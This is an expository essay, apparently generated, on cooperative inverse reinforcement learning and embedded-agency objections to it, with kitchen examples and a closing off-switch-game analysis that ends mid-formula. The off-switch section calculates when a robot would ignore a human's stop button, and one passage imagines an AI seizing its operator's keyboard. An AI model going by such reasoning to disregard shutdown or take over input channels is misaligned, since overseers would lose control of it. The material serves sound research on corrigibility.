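# Embedded-agency objections to the human–robot split in assistance games

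## Assistance games and the line between an agent and its world

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without initially knowing what that person wants. The game has two players, a human (H) and a robot (R), who share a reward function that only H knows. R has to infer the function from what H does, and because the reward is shared, R does better the more it learns. Researchers proposed the model as an alternative to the usual practice in AI, where a designer writes down an objective and the machine pursues it even if the designer got it wrong.

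Most later work on assistance games starts from the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Daniel Filan in an interview that CIRL is the simplest game in the family, and that the real game between people and advanced AI involves many humans, rewards that change over time and a great deal of missing information. For years researchers solved only toy cases with about ten possible rewards or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackles an environment with roughly 10^400 possible rewards.

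Critics from agent foundations, the study of what an agent is and how it could reason about a world that contains it, object to how assistance games divide the human from the world. Understanding their objection requires the exact definition of an assistance game and the idea of a boundary between an agent and its environment.

### The CIRL game

A CIRL game is a Markov game, which means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and on what the players do now. In symbols it is

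$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, r\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

Take a household robot that has to learn whether its owner wants coffee or tea this morning.

| Item | What it is | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states of the world | Whether the water is hot, which tin stands on the counter, what is in the cup |
| $A^H$ | H's actions | Fill the kettle, take down the coffee tin, take down the tea tin, sit down |
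| $A^R$ | R's actions | Heat the water, make coffee, make tea, wait |
| $T$ | The transition function: the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Water on the heat boils by the next step 95 times in 100 |
| $\Theta$ and $r$ | The possible reward parameters θ, and the shared reward function that θ completes | θ is "coffee" or "tea"; r pays 1 when the owner gets the drink that θ names, otherwise 0 |
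| $P_0$ | The probability of each starting state and parameter | Cold kettle, empty cup, a 0.3 chance of coffee and 0.7 of tea |
| $\gamma$ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | At 0.9, a drink one step later is worth nine-tenths as much |

The game begins by drawing the starting state and θ from $P_0$. Both players know this distribution, but only H sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, choose an action and see what the other chose. Both receive the reward, and the game moves to the next state according to the transition function. R does not observe its reward. In the formal definition, R's policy, its rule for choosing actions, uses the history of states and actions but not rewards. If R makes the wrong drink, it learns of the mistake only through what H does next.

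Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older method that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A robot that watched its owner drink coffee every morning and adopted the inferred reward as its own would end up wanting coffee. In CIRL, the robot R always aims to maximize reward for the human H, and only its estimate of what that requires changes.

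The owner in this kitchen cannot say "coffee". Speech could be one of H's actions, but Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) leave it out of a similar cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The omission represents the many wants that people find hard to put into words, and it is useful here too.

### How R learns, and why H teaches

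R learns by Bayes' rule. It holds a belief b(θ), a probability for each candidate parameter. After each of H's actions it multiplies that probability by how likely the action would have been if the candidate were true, and rescales so that the total is 1:

$$b'(\theta) \propto P(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

The first factor on the right is the human model, R's assumption about how H's actions depend on the situation and on θ. Without such an assumption, R could not learn anything about H's preferences by watching H act. A popular choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which H picks an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to someone with parameter θ and β sets how reliably H chooses the best action.

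Suppose that β is 2, that reaching for the right tin is worth 1 and reaching for the wrong tin 0, and that every other action is worth the same whichever drink the owner wants. An owner who wants coffee is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely to reach for the coffee tin as an owner who wants tea. R started the morning with a probability of 0.3 that the owner wanted coffee. Seeing the owner reach for the coffee tin raises that to 0.76, and a second, equally informative action would raise it to 0.96. Seeing the owner fill the kettle doesn't change the probability, since both drinks need hot water. If β were 0, the owner would act at random and no action would be informative.

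H benefits when R's beliefs are more accurate, because R is then more useful for the rest of the game. The shared reward alone therefore gives H an incentive to teach and R an incentive to learn. Ordinary IRL leaves out H's incentive to teach because it models her as a lone expert who does whatever earns the most reward right now, as if R were not watching.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that H can do worse by acting as if alone, even when R expects exactly that. Their proof uses a small example in which a paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. H moves first and can make two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. R then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

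Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. If H acts like an expert working alone, she makes two staples. R infers that θ is below one half and acts on the average of that range, 0.25. At 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so R makes 90 staples. Together they make 92 staples, worth 46.92 to H. If H had made one of each, R would have inferred that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, for a total worth 51. Making one of each reduces the value of H's own move by 0.02 but raises the total by more than 4.

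*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out the general rule. One of each is H's best first move whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, while an expert acting alone would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5. R has no reason to change its replies once H plays this way, so the arrangement is stable. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises modestly, from 69 to about 69.3. The theorem claims only that games like this exist.

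A simulation in the 2016 paper gave a much larger gap. A simulated H steered a path across a grid while R watched and inferred which squares were valuable. R then started from a random square and acted alone. In the paper's illustrated example, the expert demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there, while the teaching demonstration visited both good regions. The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration over 500 random reward parameters, measuring regret, the reward that R lost by not knowing θ. With three features in the reward function, regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after teaching ones; with ten features, it was 16.1 and 4.3. The teacher was an algorithm that knew how R would learn, so these results measure the benefit of ideal teaching and don't measure how well people teach.

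A robot that keeps using the lone-expert model can also become impossible to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), a person, H, and a robot, R, stack blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, placing a block to the side is the only good move for the first shape, while for the second, an L, placing a block to the side or on top is equally good. H wants the first shape and so places a block to the side. This raises R's probability for that shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational R takes H to be. If b is 0.3, the new probability is at most about 0.46. R would change course only above 0.5, so it finishes the L, and no move available to H can prevent this.

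This limit disappears if H chooses her actions to teach the robot. If she wants the L, she has a reason to put the block on top, because no one who wanted the first shape would put it there. A robot that expects this can interpret a block placed to the side as a request for the first shape, so it can tell from a single action which shape she wants.

### Two players, one planner

Planning for a team whose members see different things is hard in general because each member has to keep track of what the others believe. The computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL avoids most of this difficulty because θ is the only thing H knows that R does not.

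The 2016 paper exploits this by replacing the two players with a single coordinator, who sees only what both players see and so does not see θ. At each step the coordinator gives R an action and gives H a rule that assigns an action to every possible value of θ. For example, the rule might have H take down the coffee tin if she wants coffee and the tea tin if she wants tea. H then takes the action assigned to the actual value of θ. The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for any pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same total reward, and that the POMDP has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and R's belief, plus θ itself in H's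 case, so R does not need to remember the history that led to its belief.

The reduced problem can still be very large. Malik and colleagues count the coordinator's options at each step as $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|$. In the kitchen, with four actions for each player, that makes 64 options for two drinks and more than four million for ten. Since H has full information, Malik and colleagues can calculate her best action directly from R's plan instead of searching through every possible rule for her, which reduces the count to R's four actions. Their method also works for an H who makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend in a known way on the values of her actions.

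This describes the best that H and R could do if somebody could program both beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that nobody can, and leave for later work the question of how two independent players arrive at compatible policies. Hadfield-Menell later showed that a CIRL game can have several stable pairs of policies, some worse than others. Two pairs can be equally good even though R interprets the same behaviour in opposite ways under each, so H has to know which pair R is using.

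### The Cartesian boundary

If the kitchen's owner followed a fixed habit that depended only on the state and θ, a modeller could also treat her as part of the environment and leave R as the only agent. Alan Fern and colleagues did this in 2014 in what they called a hidden-goal MDP, a close relative of CIRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made H a second decision-maker, because they wanted to represent her reasons for teaching.

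The modeller draws a line between a decision-maker and the world. Theorists call this line a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different substances. In *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines it strictly, so that only sensory information goes in and only motor commands come out. He gives two examples of events that would be impossible if the boundary were real. A psychedelic mushroom changes how the eater thinks, which is different from showing the eater something new, and an agent that drops an anvil on its own head stops thinking.

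*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the boundary between an agent and its world with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. For him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and playing well means finding the presses that lead to the best results. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself.

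Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice is part of that world, which makes it hard to say what choosing means. Suppose she can take five dollars or ten, and knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the ten. Taking the five then has probability zero, so using ordinary conditional probability to work out what would follow from taking it requires dividing zero by zero. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can alter her and she can alter herself, for better or worse.

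Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded. They say an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of parts like those of the environment. People fit this description. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* describes a human as one collection of atoms in the physical universe, with the same type of atoms inside as outside.

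The purest case of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, an idealized reasoner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At step k, with the last step at m, AIXI chooses its action by the formula

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that could be the environment, taking AIXI's actions as input and returning observations o and rewards r. U is the machine that runs it. A program that is ℓ bits long gets weight 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one, and simple worlds start out more plausible than complicated ones. AIXI excludes programs that don't match what it has already seen. It then adds up the rewards each remaining program would give, weights the totals,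 and takes the action with the highest expected total, assuming it will keep choosing well afterwards.

The actions enter q from outside, as button presses enter Alexei's game. No q can contain the process that chooses them, because each q is an ordinary program and no computer can carry out AIXI's calculation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among the first one's hypotheses. This violates realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, so guarantees that rest on it no longer apply.

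Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI partly as a foil and partly as a standard, since they would like to understand Emmy as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei. Hutter has since joined the effort with *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), which aims to turn the commonly alleged failures of AIXI as an embedded agent into theorems, using a variant of AIXI. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines an embedded agent as an automaton that the environment's own dynamics simulate within a finite part of its state, so the agent has no separate existence that a boundary could protect.

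### What a CIRL game fixes in advance

In a CIRL game, the human H and the robot R each choose their own actions and observe the same world state. Whoever defines the game must specify five things before either player acts.

1. Who H is. There is one human player, and R knows which part of the world she is. If a guest wanders into the kitchen and opens the tea tin, the guest's behaviour belongs to the transition function and is no direct evidence about θ.

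2. What H can do. The set $A^H$ is a complete list of H's actions, and R sees each one without error. In the kitchen there are four. A yawn or a glance at the clock is not on the list, so it can reach R only if the modeller has made it part of the state.

3. A θ that nothing in the game can change. The 2016 definition calls the parameter static, and Malik and colleagues write into their equations that θ at the next step equals θ at this one. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, allow a different preference in every round, but the whole sequence is in place before the first move and cannot respond to play. They treat preferences that do respond as a separate case, and prove that there are fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance in it.

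4. Rules known to both players. H and R both know the action sets, the transition function, the form of the reward function and the odds in $P_0$. Lazarski and Fisac point out what the shared odds make possible: for any given human policy, H can compute R's belief as well as R can. A teacher needs to know what the pupil thinks.

5. One shared description of states. H and R observe the same state, drawn from the same set $S$, and the reward function takes that state as its input. When the owner wants coffee, "coffee in the cup" is already one of the conditions that R can represent, and it means the same thing to both of them.

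## The general objection: the human is treated as a player outside the world

Critics from agent foundations think that these five assumptions go wrong for a common reason. Their argument has three premises:

1. What researchers have proved about CIRL holds for games of CIRL's form.
2. A real person and a real robot do not form such a game, because both are parts of one physical world.
3. The mismatch matters more as the robot becomes more capable.

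If all of this is right, the proofs give the least assurance about the robots people have most reason to worry about. No single critic lays the argument out this way. Its pieces come from papers, essays and comment threads from 2019 and 2020, and some of the best replies are in the same threads.

### What the proofs cover

The proofs hold only for games of CIRL's form. But researchers have already loosened some of the proofs' conditions, and a defender could hope that they will loosen enough of them for the proofs to cover a real kitchen.

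Early analyses assumed that both players see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops that assumption. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study an assistant that sees only the human's actions, and they still find efficient learning algorithms for repeated play. They measure success by "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned and what the best joint policies in hindsight would have earned.

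Both changes concern what a player can see. H is still a separate player with a fixed list of actions, and that list matters more when her actions are R's only source of information. So this kind of progress is useful but doesn't address the critics' objection.

### Why a person is not a CIRL player

The critics have to show that CIRL leaves out something that matters to R's job. Pointing out that people are physical doesn't establish much, because every game leaves out most of the world. Two chess players are physical too, and either could drug the other, yet the theory of chess describes their game well.

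In CIRL, the state can be as detailed as the modeller likes. It can include the owner's body, her tiredness and even her brain, and the transition function can describe how R affects all of these. But the game treats H, who chooses the actions, as separate from the owner described in the state, so it cannot represent R affecting H's ability to choose. Suppose the robot knocks a pan off a shelf and stuns the owner. The state can record the blow, and the modeller can specify that a stunned owner's actions have no effect. At the next step, however, H still chooses from the same four actions, still knows θ and still chooses as well as before.

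Demski and Garrabrant trace the separation to game theory in general. A lone agent like AIXI can be larger than its world, but several agents cannot each be larger than a world that contains the others. Game theorists therefore split the world into "agent" and "non-agent" parts and treat the agents specially. Demski and Garrabrant consider this almost as bad as putting the agent outside the world.

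They illustrate the difficulty with rock-paper-scissors. If both players want to win and can predict each other, any definite prediction of a player's move fails, because that player will foresee the response and choose another move. The standard solution in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Here, each player chooses each move a third of the time. But this works only because the theorist tells each player how the other plays. An optimal CIRL pair is similar, since the coordinator in the 2016 proof gives each player a policy that already fits the other's.

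Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano devised a partial remedy in 2015, called "reflective oracles". These are imaginary devices that answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle, and they answer at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An agent with access to a reflective oracle can model another agent as one more computation in its environment, with no special category for players. Such an agent is not outside the world in the way AIXI is, but it is just as idealized because it needs unlimited computing power.

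In *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* (December 2019), John Wentworth applied the argument to people. He argued that many, arguably most, of the problems in building a reliable pointer to human values are problems about embedded agents in general. A pointer to values is an indirect specification of what to optimize, such as "whatever this person wants". In a reply under the post, one of the two people who wrote *Embedded Agency* recalled presenting an early version the night before a workshop on human rationality, so that the audience could draw analogies between the two subjects in both directions.

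Wentworth gives a series of cases, from a cat walking across a keyboard whose input an AI treats as its user's voice to a person whose preferences differ when drunk and when sober. Several bear directly on whether a person can be H, which CIRL models as a single player with a single θ. For example, people play idle computer games while another part of them wishes they would work, and nobody knows which part, if any, holds the person's true values.

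Options that nobody takes can also matter to people. Wentworth enjoys a meal more if he didn't have to pass up something nearly as good, and people often resent being forced into a choice they would have made anyway. Suppose two mornings in the kitchen both end with coffee in the cup, but on the second the robot had locked the tea away. If the state includes only the cup, both mornings get a reward of 1. The modeller can add "tea was available" to the state, but then has to define availability and decide whether a locked cupboard counts against R if the owner would never have opened it.

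Some of the cases give the objection weaker support. Wentworth once reversed a political position in about half an hour after hearing a new argument, and he counts such changes as an embedded-agency problem because people don't know everything that follows from their beliefs. A commenter on the post objected that this comes from having a finite mind and has little to do with being inside the world. That seems right, since a person outside the universe with an ordinary brain would also be surprised by arguments, and a modeller can give H limited reasoning without moving any boundary. Demski and Garrabrant list being smaller than the world as a mark of embeddedness, so the disagreement is partly about what "embedded" means, but the example doesn't support the case against a separate H.

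Wentworth expects that patching the cases one at a time will produce a tangle, and would rather look for a mathematical framework that covers them all. In the comments he compares this with what game theory did for intuitions about strategic behaviour. He also argues that the trouble extends beyond machines that learn values, because even a machine that leaves every value judgement to a human operator still has to pick out the operator.

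### Flint, Shah and the rainforest

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, explicitly applied the objection to assistance games in 2020, after attending the annual workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. He liked the group's main idea that a machine should keep learning what people want instead of receiving a complete objective at the start. But he noticed that this approach still assumes the human has objectives, and he asked what it would take to build a machine that assists a rainforest.

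The plants and animals of a rainforest spend much of their energy competing with one another, so it is hard to find one set of objectives that the whole forest pursues. Yet felling all the trees in a large area clearly damages the forest, and preventing this protects it. Flint thinks people differ from rainforests only in degree. Calling someone an agent is a compact description that works at a certain level of detail but fails on closer inspection.

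Rohin Shah, then at CHAI, answered with the statisticians' saying that all models are wrong and some are useful. Any system will contain a misspecified model, so he is unmoved by the claim that a model is misspecified and the robot "might misbehave". He wants to know exactly how it will misbehave before he decides whether to care.

He did grant that a strict agent assumption looks bad, chiefly because preferences change. A modeller could keep θ fixed by writing the changes into it, so that Alice prefers sweet things from 2000 to 2010 and healthy things from 2010 to 2020. But a robot that had learned this θ might not know what to cook for her in 2021.

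The rainforest example didn't persuade Shah, who thought that helping something makes sense only so far as one can see it as pursuing a goal. If nobody can see the forest that way, "help the rainforest" could only mean "do what environmentalists want", which is a statement about people. Flint countered with countries, jellyfish and trees, arguing that anyone can help a tree by watering it and cleaning parasites off the bark, whether or not it has goals. Shah replied that a tree takes in water and makes seeds in a way that wouldn't happen by chance, so helping it means making it more successful at those things. He was willing to replace "agent" with Flint's broader notion of an optimizing system, roughly anything that keeps moving toward some range of states, and he expected assistance games could be generalized in the same way. Flint suspected that one can help a living thing without any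 concept of agency, though he admitted he didn't know how.

Flint's best point was his reply to the saying about models. He said the agent model has two uses. Designers use it to think about the machine, and they can drop it when it stops fitting. The machine also uses it to interpret the human, and nobody can count on correcting that use later unless the designers have worked out how the machine could revise its idea of what a human is.

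Shah ultimately conceded that the criticism would be correct if the plan were literally to run an optimal pair of strategies for a CIRL game, and that the fixed reward function would then be the most glaring fault. But he saw no reason why the criticism should apply to an intelligent AI system built in the default way. In his view, the difficulty with such a system is making it want to help, because it will be competent enough to work out what helping involves.

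The CIRL theorems are about optimal strategy pairs. Shah therefore gives up the theorems as direct assurance about a real robot but keeps the game as a way of thinking about what good assistance looks like. He had similarly taken the 2016 paper's results on teaching as examples of what the formalism allows. He and Flint mostly agree that people are not CIRL players, but they disagree about how much harm it does to treat them as if they were.

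Shah's demand for an exact failure is fair, and there is a small one in the kitchen example. Once the water is hot, the owner takes down one of the two tins. With β at 2, she takes the tin for the drink she wants 88% of the time. R starts with a probability of 0.3 for coffee, watches which tin she takes and makes that drink, so it is also right 88% of the time. One morning R stops in front of the coffee shelf. The owner can't reach past it, so she takes down the tea tin whichever drink she wants. R's human model treats the tin as her free choice, so R becomes 95% sure that she wants tea. If R stands there every morning, it will make tea every time with the same 95% confidence, but it will be right only 70% of the time.

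Once someone has noticed the problem, it is easy to fix by adding R's position to the state and letting the human model depend on it. Shah's view of modelling fits this example well, because a specific fault has a specific fix, but Wentworth worries about faults that nobody has noticed yet.

### Whether capability makes the mismatch worse

Demski and Garrabrant make the standard point that optimization amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. It should also amplify slight errors about who the human is and how she acts, because a stronger planner searches more plans, and some will score well only because of the error.

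A toy calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that one plan in a thousand, independently of the others, gets a spuriously high score because of something the model omits. A robot that considers four plans has a 0.4% chance of encountering at least one such plan. The chance rises to 63% with a thousand plans and to more than 99.9% with ten thousand. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but any rate above zero gives the same pattern.

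A more capable robot also predicts better, though, which counts against the premise. A robot that understands how far people can reach and how high shelves are will know that the owner couldn't reach the coffee. The premise therefore holds only for a robot whose planning improves faster than its model of the human.

The robot in a CIRL game is such a robot. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the candidate values of θ. More computing power lets R find better plans, but no amount of evidence could lead it to conclude that the tea tin came down because the coffee was out of reach, since that explanation isn't among its hypotheses. This limitation strengthens Flint's point about the second use of the agent model. He also expects that a machine with a detailed enough model of the world will eventually find its own computing hardware in that model and have to reason about predicting its own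 behaviour. If its designers assumed throughout that agents stand apart from the world, they will have no other approach to fall back on. Flint gives no worked example of this problem, so by Shah's standard it remains a worry.

### Folding the human into the environment

One repair removes the second player, as Fern and colleagues did in their hidden-goal MDP. Shah and co-authors showed in 2020, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, that for any fixed human policy, finding R's best response is the same as solving a POMDP. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and the new transition function absorbs H's behaviour:

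$$T'(s', \theta \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

The probability of a next state is the sum, over everything the owner might do, of the probability that she does it times the probability that it leads to that state given R's action. In the kitchen with hot water, the coffee tin comes down with probability 0.88 if θ is coffee and 0.12 if θ is tea. R initially gives coffee a probability of 0.3, so it expects to see the coffee tin with probability 0.35, and seeing it changes R's belief exactly as in the two-player game.

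This is an improvement because the policy π^H can depend on anything in the state, so the pan can now affect the owner's decisions. If she is stunned, she can choose badly or not at all, and if the robot is in her way, she can take the wrong tin. But H can no longer adapt her teaching to R in the folded model, because her policy is fixed before R has one.

It also keeps the split, in a less visible place. Somebody still has to say which hidden variable stands for what the owner wants. Consider a second modeller who gets the labels the wrong way round:

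| | Starting chance that θ is coffee | Chance of the coffee tin if θ is coffee | Chance of the coffee tin if θ is tea | Overall chance of seeing the coffee tin | What R makes after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.35 | Coffee |
| Second model | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.35 | Tea |

The two models make the same predictions about everything R can observe, on this morning and every later one. R doesn't observe its reward, so it can never learn from observation which model is right. If it acts on the wrong one, it serves the owner the opposite of what she wants.

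The modeller also has to specify which events depend on θ. In the kitchen, the movement of the tins does and the boiling of the water doesn't. The mathematics of POMDPs doesn't require this choice. If the modeller wrote that the water boils by the next step with probability 0.95 when θ is coffee and 0.5 when θ is tea, R would treat a boiling kettle as evidence about the owner's wishes and raise its belief in coffee from 0.3 to 0.45. The modeller therefore still draws the line that separates H from the world in the two-player game, but in the folded model it separates the events that depend on θ from those that don't.

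Dropping θ doesn't remove the line either. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose a robot that increases a person's ability to control her surroundings without trying to infer her goal. They formalize this ability as empowerment, which measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. An owner who can reliably bring about any of four outcomes has two bits of empowerment, and a robot that blocks a shelf and leaves her with two outcomes reduces it to one bit. This robot has no labels for "coffee" and "tea" to confuse. But the calculation needs a list of the owner's actions, because the kettle and the guest also determine what happens next, and R is supposed to empower only the owner.

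### What recent systems still specify by hand

The largest working example of a folded human is *AssistanceZero*, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a Minecraft-like world without seeing the plan. The researchers first learn a human policy by imitation, then hold it fixed while they train the assistant. The assistant's neural network learns to predict rewards and the human's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

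Working alone, the simulated human completed 71% of the goal house with 200 block placements and removals. With the *AssistanceZero* assistant, the pair completed 80%, and the human needed only 158 placements and removals. The assistant built 27% of the goal, compared with 7% for the best assistant trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method without the planning step. Real participants also needed fewer actions with the *AssistanceZero* assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

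At the opposite extreme of size, Lazarski and Fisac published their block-stacking analysis in July 2026. They prove that teaching R the goal with a single action is optimal whenever each goal has its own best signals and using them costs H nothing. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions. Between them, the two works show what modellers still supply in advance:

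| | *AssistanceZero* | Lazarski and Fisac |
|---|---|---|
| Who H is | One of two figures in the grid | The player who moves first in each round |
| H's actions | Wait, move, place a block, break a block: over 20,000 possibilities once location and block type count | Put the next block to the side or on top |
| What θ can be | A complete grid of blocks | One of two shapes |
| How H chooses | Learned by imitation, then fixed | Calculated from her goal and an assumed degree of rationality |
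| How the world divides up | 11 × 10 × 10 cells, ten block types including air | Structures that differ only in position or compass direction count as the same |

*AssistanceZero* learns a great deal about what the human wants and will do, all within categories that the researchers chose. In Minecraft the choice is harmless because the software enforces it. A participant can affect the shared world only through the game's commands, and the assistant can't act outside the game. During a session she is in Alexei's position, a player outside the game world. The study is therefore good evidence that assistance games can work at scale when this boundary is enforced, but it leaves open what happens without one. The researchers hope to extend the method to coding assistants, where θ might be a set of tests that the finished program should pass, but a programmer at work isn't separated from the assistant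 by an enforced boundary.

In the block-stacking example, what the robot infers can depend heavily on how the modeller counts actions. The lone-expert robot's belief in the first shape starts at 0.3 and can rise to at most 0.46, but that limit depends on counting "to the side" as one action. Suppose the modeller had counted the four compass directions separately, all equally good for either shape. A perfectly rational H who wanted the first shape would then choose each direction a quarter of the time, and one who wanted the L would choose each a fifth of the time, since she could also build upward. R's belief would rise only to 0.35, even though the person and the blocks are the same. Lazarski and Fisac sensibly group equivalent moves together to avoid this effect, but to do so they must already know which differences don't matter to H.

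They also leave out moves such as putting a block down far from the others, because these are very unlikely under either goal. They say a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. This is a practical answer to part of the general objection, since a robot that stops when its human model fails can do less damage. But it works only when the failure produces behavior that looks strange, and a person taking a tea tin down from the shelf looks normal even when a robot is parked in front of the coffee.

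Lazarski and Fisac argue that a robot which expects to be taught gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. If the robot assumes H is perfectly rational, a single block moved to the side makes it certain of the first shape, even if H's sleeve knocked the block there.

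## What counts as the human's action

A CIRL robot sees H's choices directly, so it has no way to distinguish something she did from an accident, such as her sleeve knocking over a block. A real robot receives keystrokes, sounds and camera images, and its designers must decide which of these count as the human's actions. They must also decide what else she could have done, because R learns from an action by comparing it with the alternatives.

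### The keyboard and the cat

Wentworth's *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* describes an AI that communicates with its operator through a screen and keyboard, and tries to work out what she wants from her keystrokes. He lists three ways this could fail. The AI could seize control of the keyboard, on purpose or by accident. A cat could occasionally walk across the keys, and the AI could mistake its input for the operator's. Or the programmers could add a filter to block the cat's input that also removes some confusing but important input from the operator.

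Wentworth blames all three on the lack of a well-defined output channel. Voice recognition might be somewhat better than a keyboard, but he expects it to run into similar trouble eventually. In his view, nothing in the world corresponds exactly to a person's output channel, so the AI can't solve the problem by being uncertain about where the channel is.

A commenter on the post disagreed, writing that channels do exist but that nobody can build a tamper-proof one, which would guarantee that everything on it came from a certain source. Another comment in the thread links this to "physical universality", roughly the property that one can always change the inside of a region by arranging its surroundings. In such a world, nobody can build a perfect wall, and no boundary around a person or a keyboard is guaranteed to last. The comment calls the property only semi-plausible for our universe.

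Suppose the kitchen's owner orders her drink by pressing C or T three times. Each press is right 88% of the time, and R initially assigns coffee a probability of 0.3. If R receives three C's and assumes the owner typed them, its probability for coffee rises above 0.99. If R instead knows that half of all orders come from the cat, which is equally likely to lie on either key, the probability rises only to 0.50. A filter that discarded every triple letter would leave it at 0.3, which ignores the evidence that the three C's still provide. It would also discard the input of an owner who presses one key repeatedly in an emergency.

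The robot that knows about the cat treats each keyboard input as having several possible causes and weighs how likely each one is, so it doesn't need an exact channel. Wentworth's stronger claim therefore holds only for uncertainty about which channel is the right one. Hypotheses such as "the channel is the keyboard" and "the channel is the microphone" are all false, so dividing probability among them is no use, but it does help for R to be uncertain about what caused each input.

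The commenter's reply is also incomplete. Wentworth asked for a channel that carries everything the person expresses and nothing else, and a tamper-proof keyboard would meet only the second condition. The owner might also sigh, point at a shelf or walk out of the room, and R could learn about θ from any of these. R handled the cat well only because somebody had told it how the owner and the cat each type, and how often. Without that information, R would first have to work out which of the causes in its world is the owner.

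### The off-switch game

One message that a person badly needs to get through to a robot is "stop". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study it in an assistance game with one move for each player. R is considering an action that is worth U to H. H knows U and R doesn't. R moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, without giving H a say. This is worth U.
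- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell H what it plans to do and wait. H then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that R never loses by waiting if H is rational, which here means that she stops R exactly when U is negative. If R thinks that U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. R can infer that the action is good for H if she lets it continue, and bad for her if she stops it.

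Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for a perfect human to decide is worth 6, because R still gets +10 in the good cases but gets 0 in the bad ones.

Now let something flip H's signal with probability ε. The cat might step on the button, or a wire might be loose. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth

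$$6(1-\varepsilon) - 4\varepsilon = 6 - 10\varepsilon$$

This beats acting immediately only when ε is below 0.4. At exactly 0.4, a "stop" signal leaves R with even odds that the action is good, so R gains nothing by obeying it.

R can only act on what it believes about ε, and that belief can be wrong. If R believes ε is 0 when it is actually 0.5, R waits, expecting 6, and gets 1. The opposite mistake seems more worrying. If the button works perfectly but R believes ε is 0.5, R ignores the button and acts. It gets 2 instead of 6, and the owner can't stop it in the 40% of cases where she would want to.

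Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If R's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over R's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

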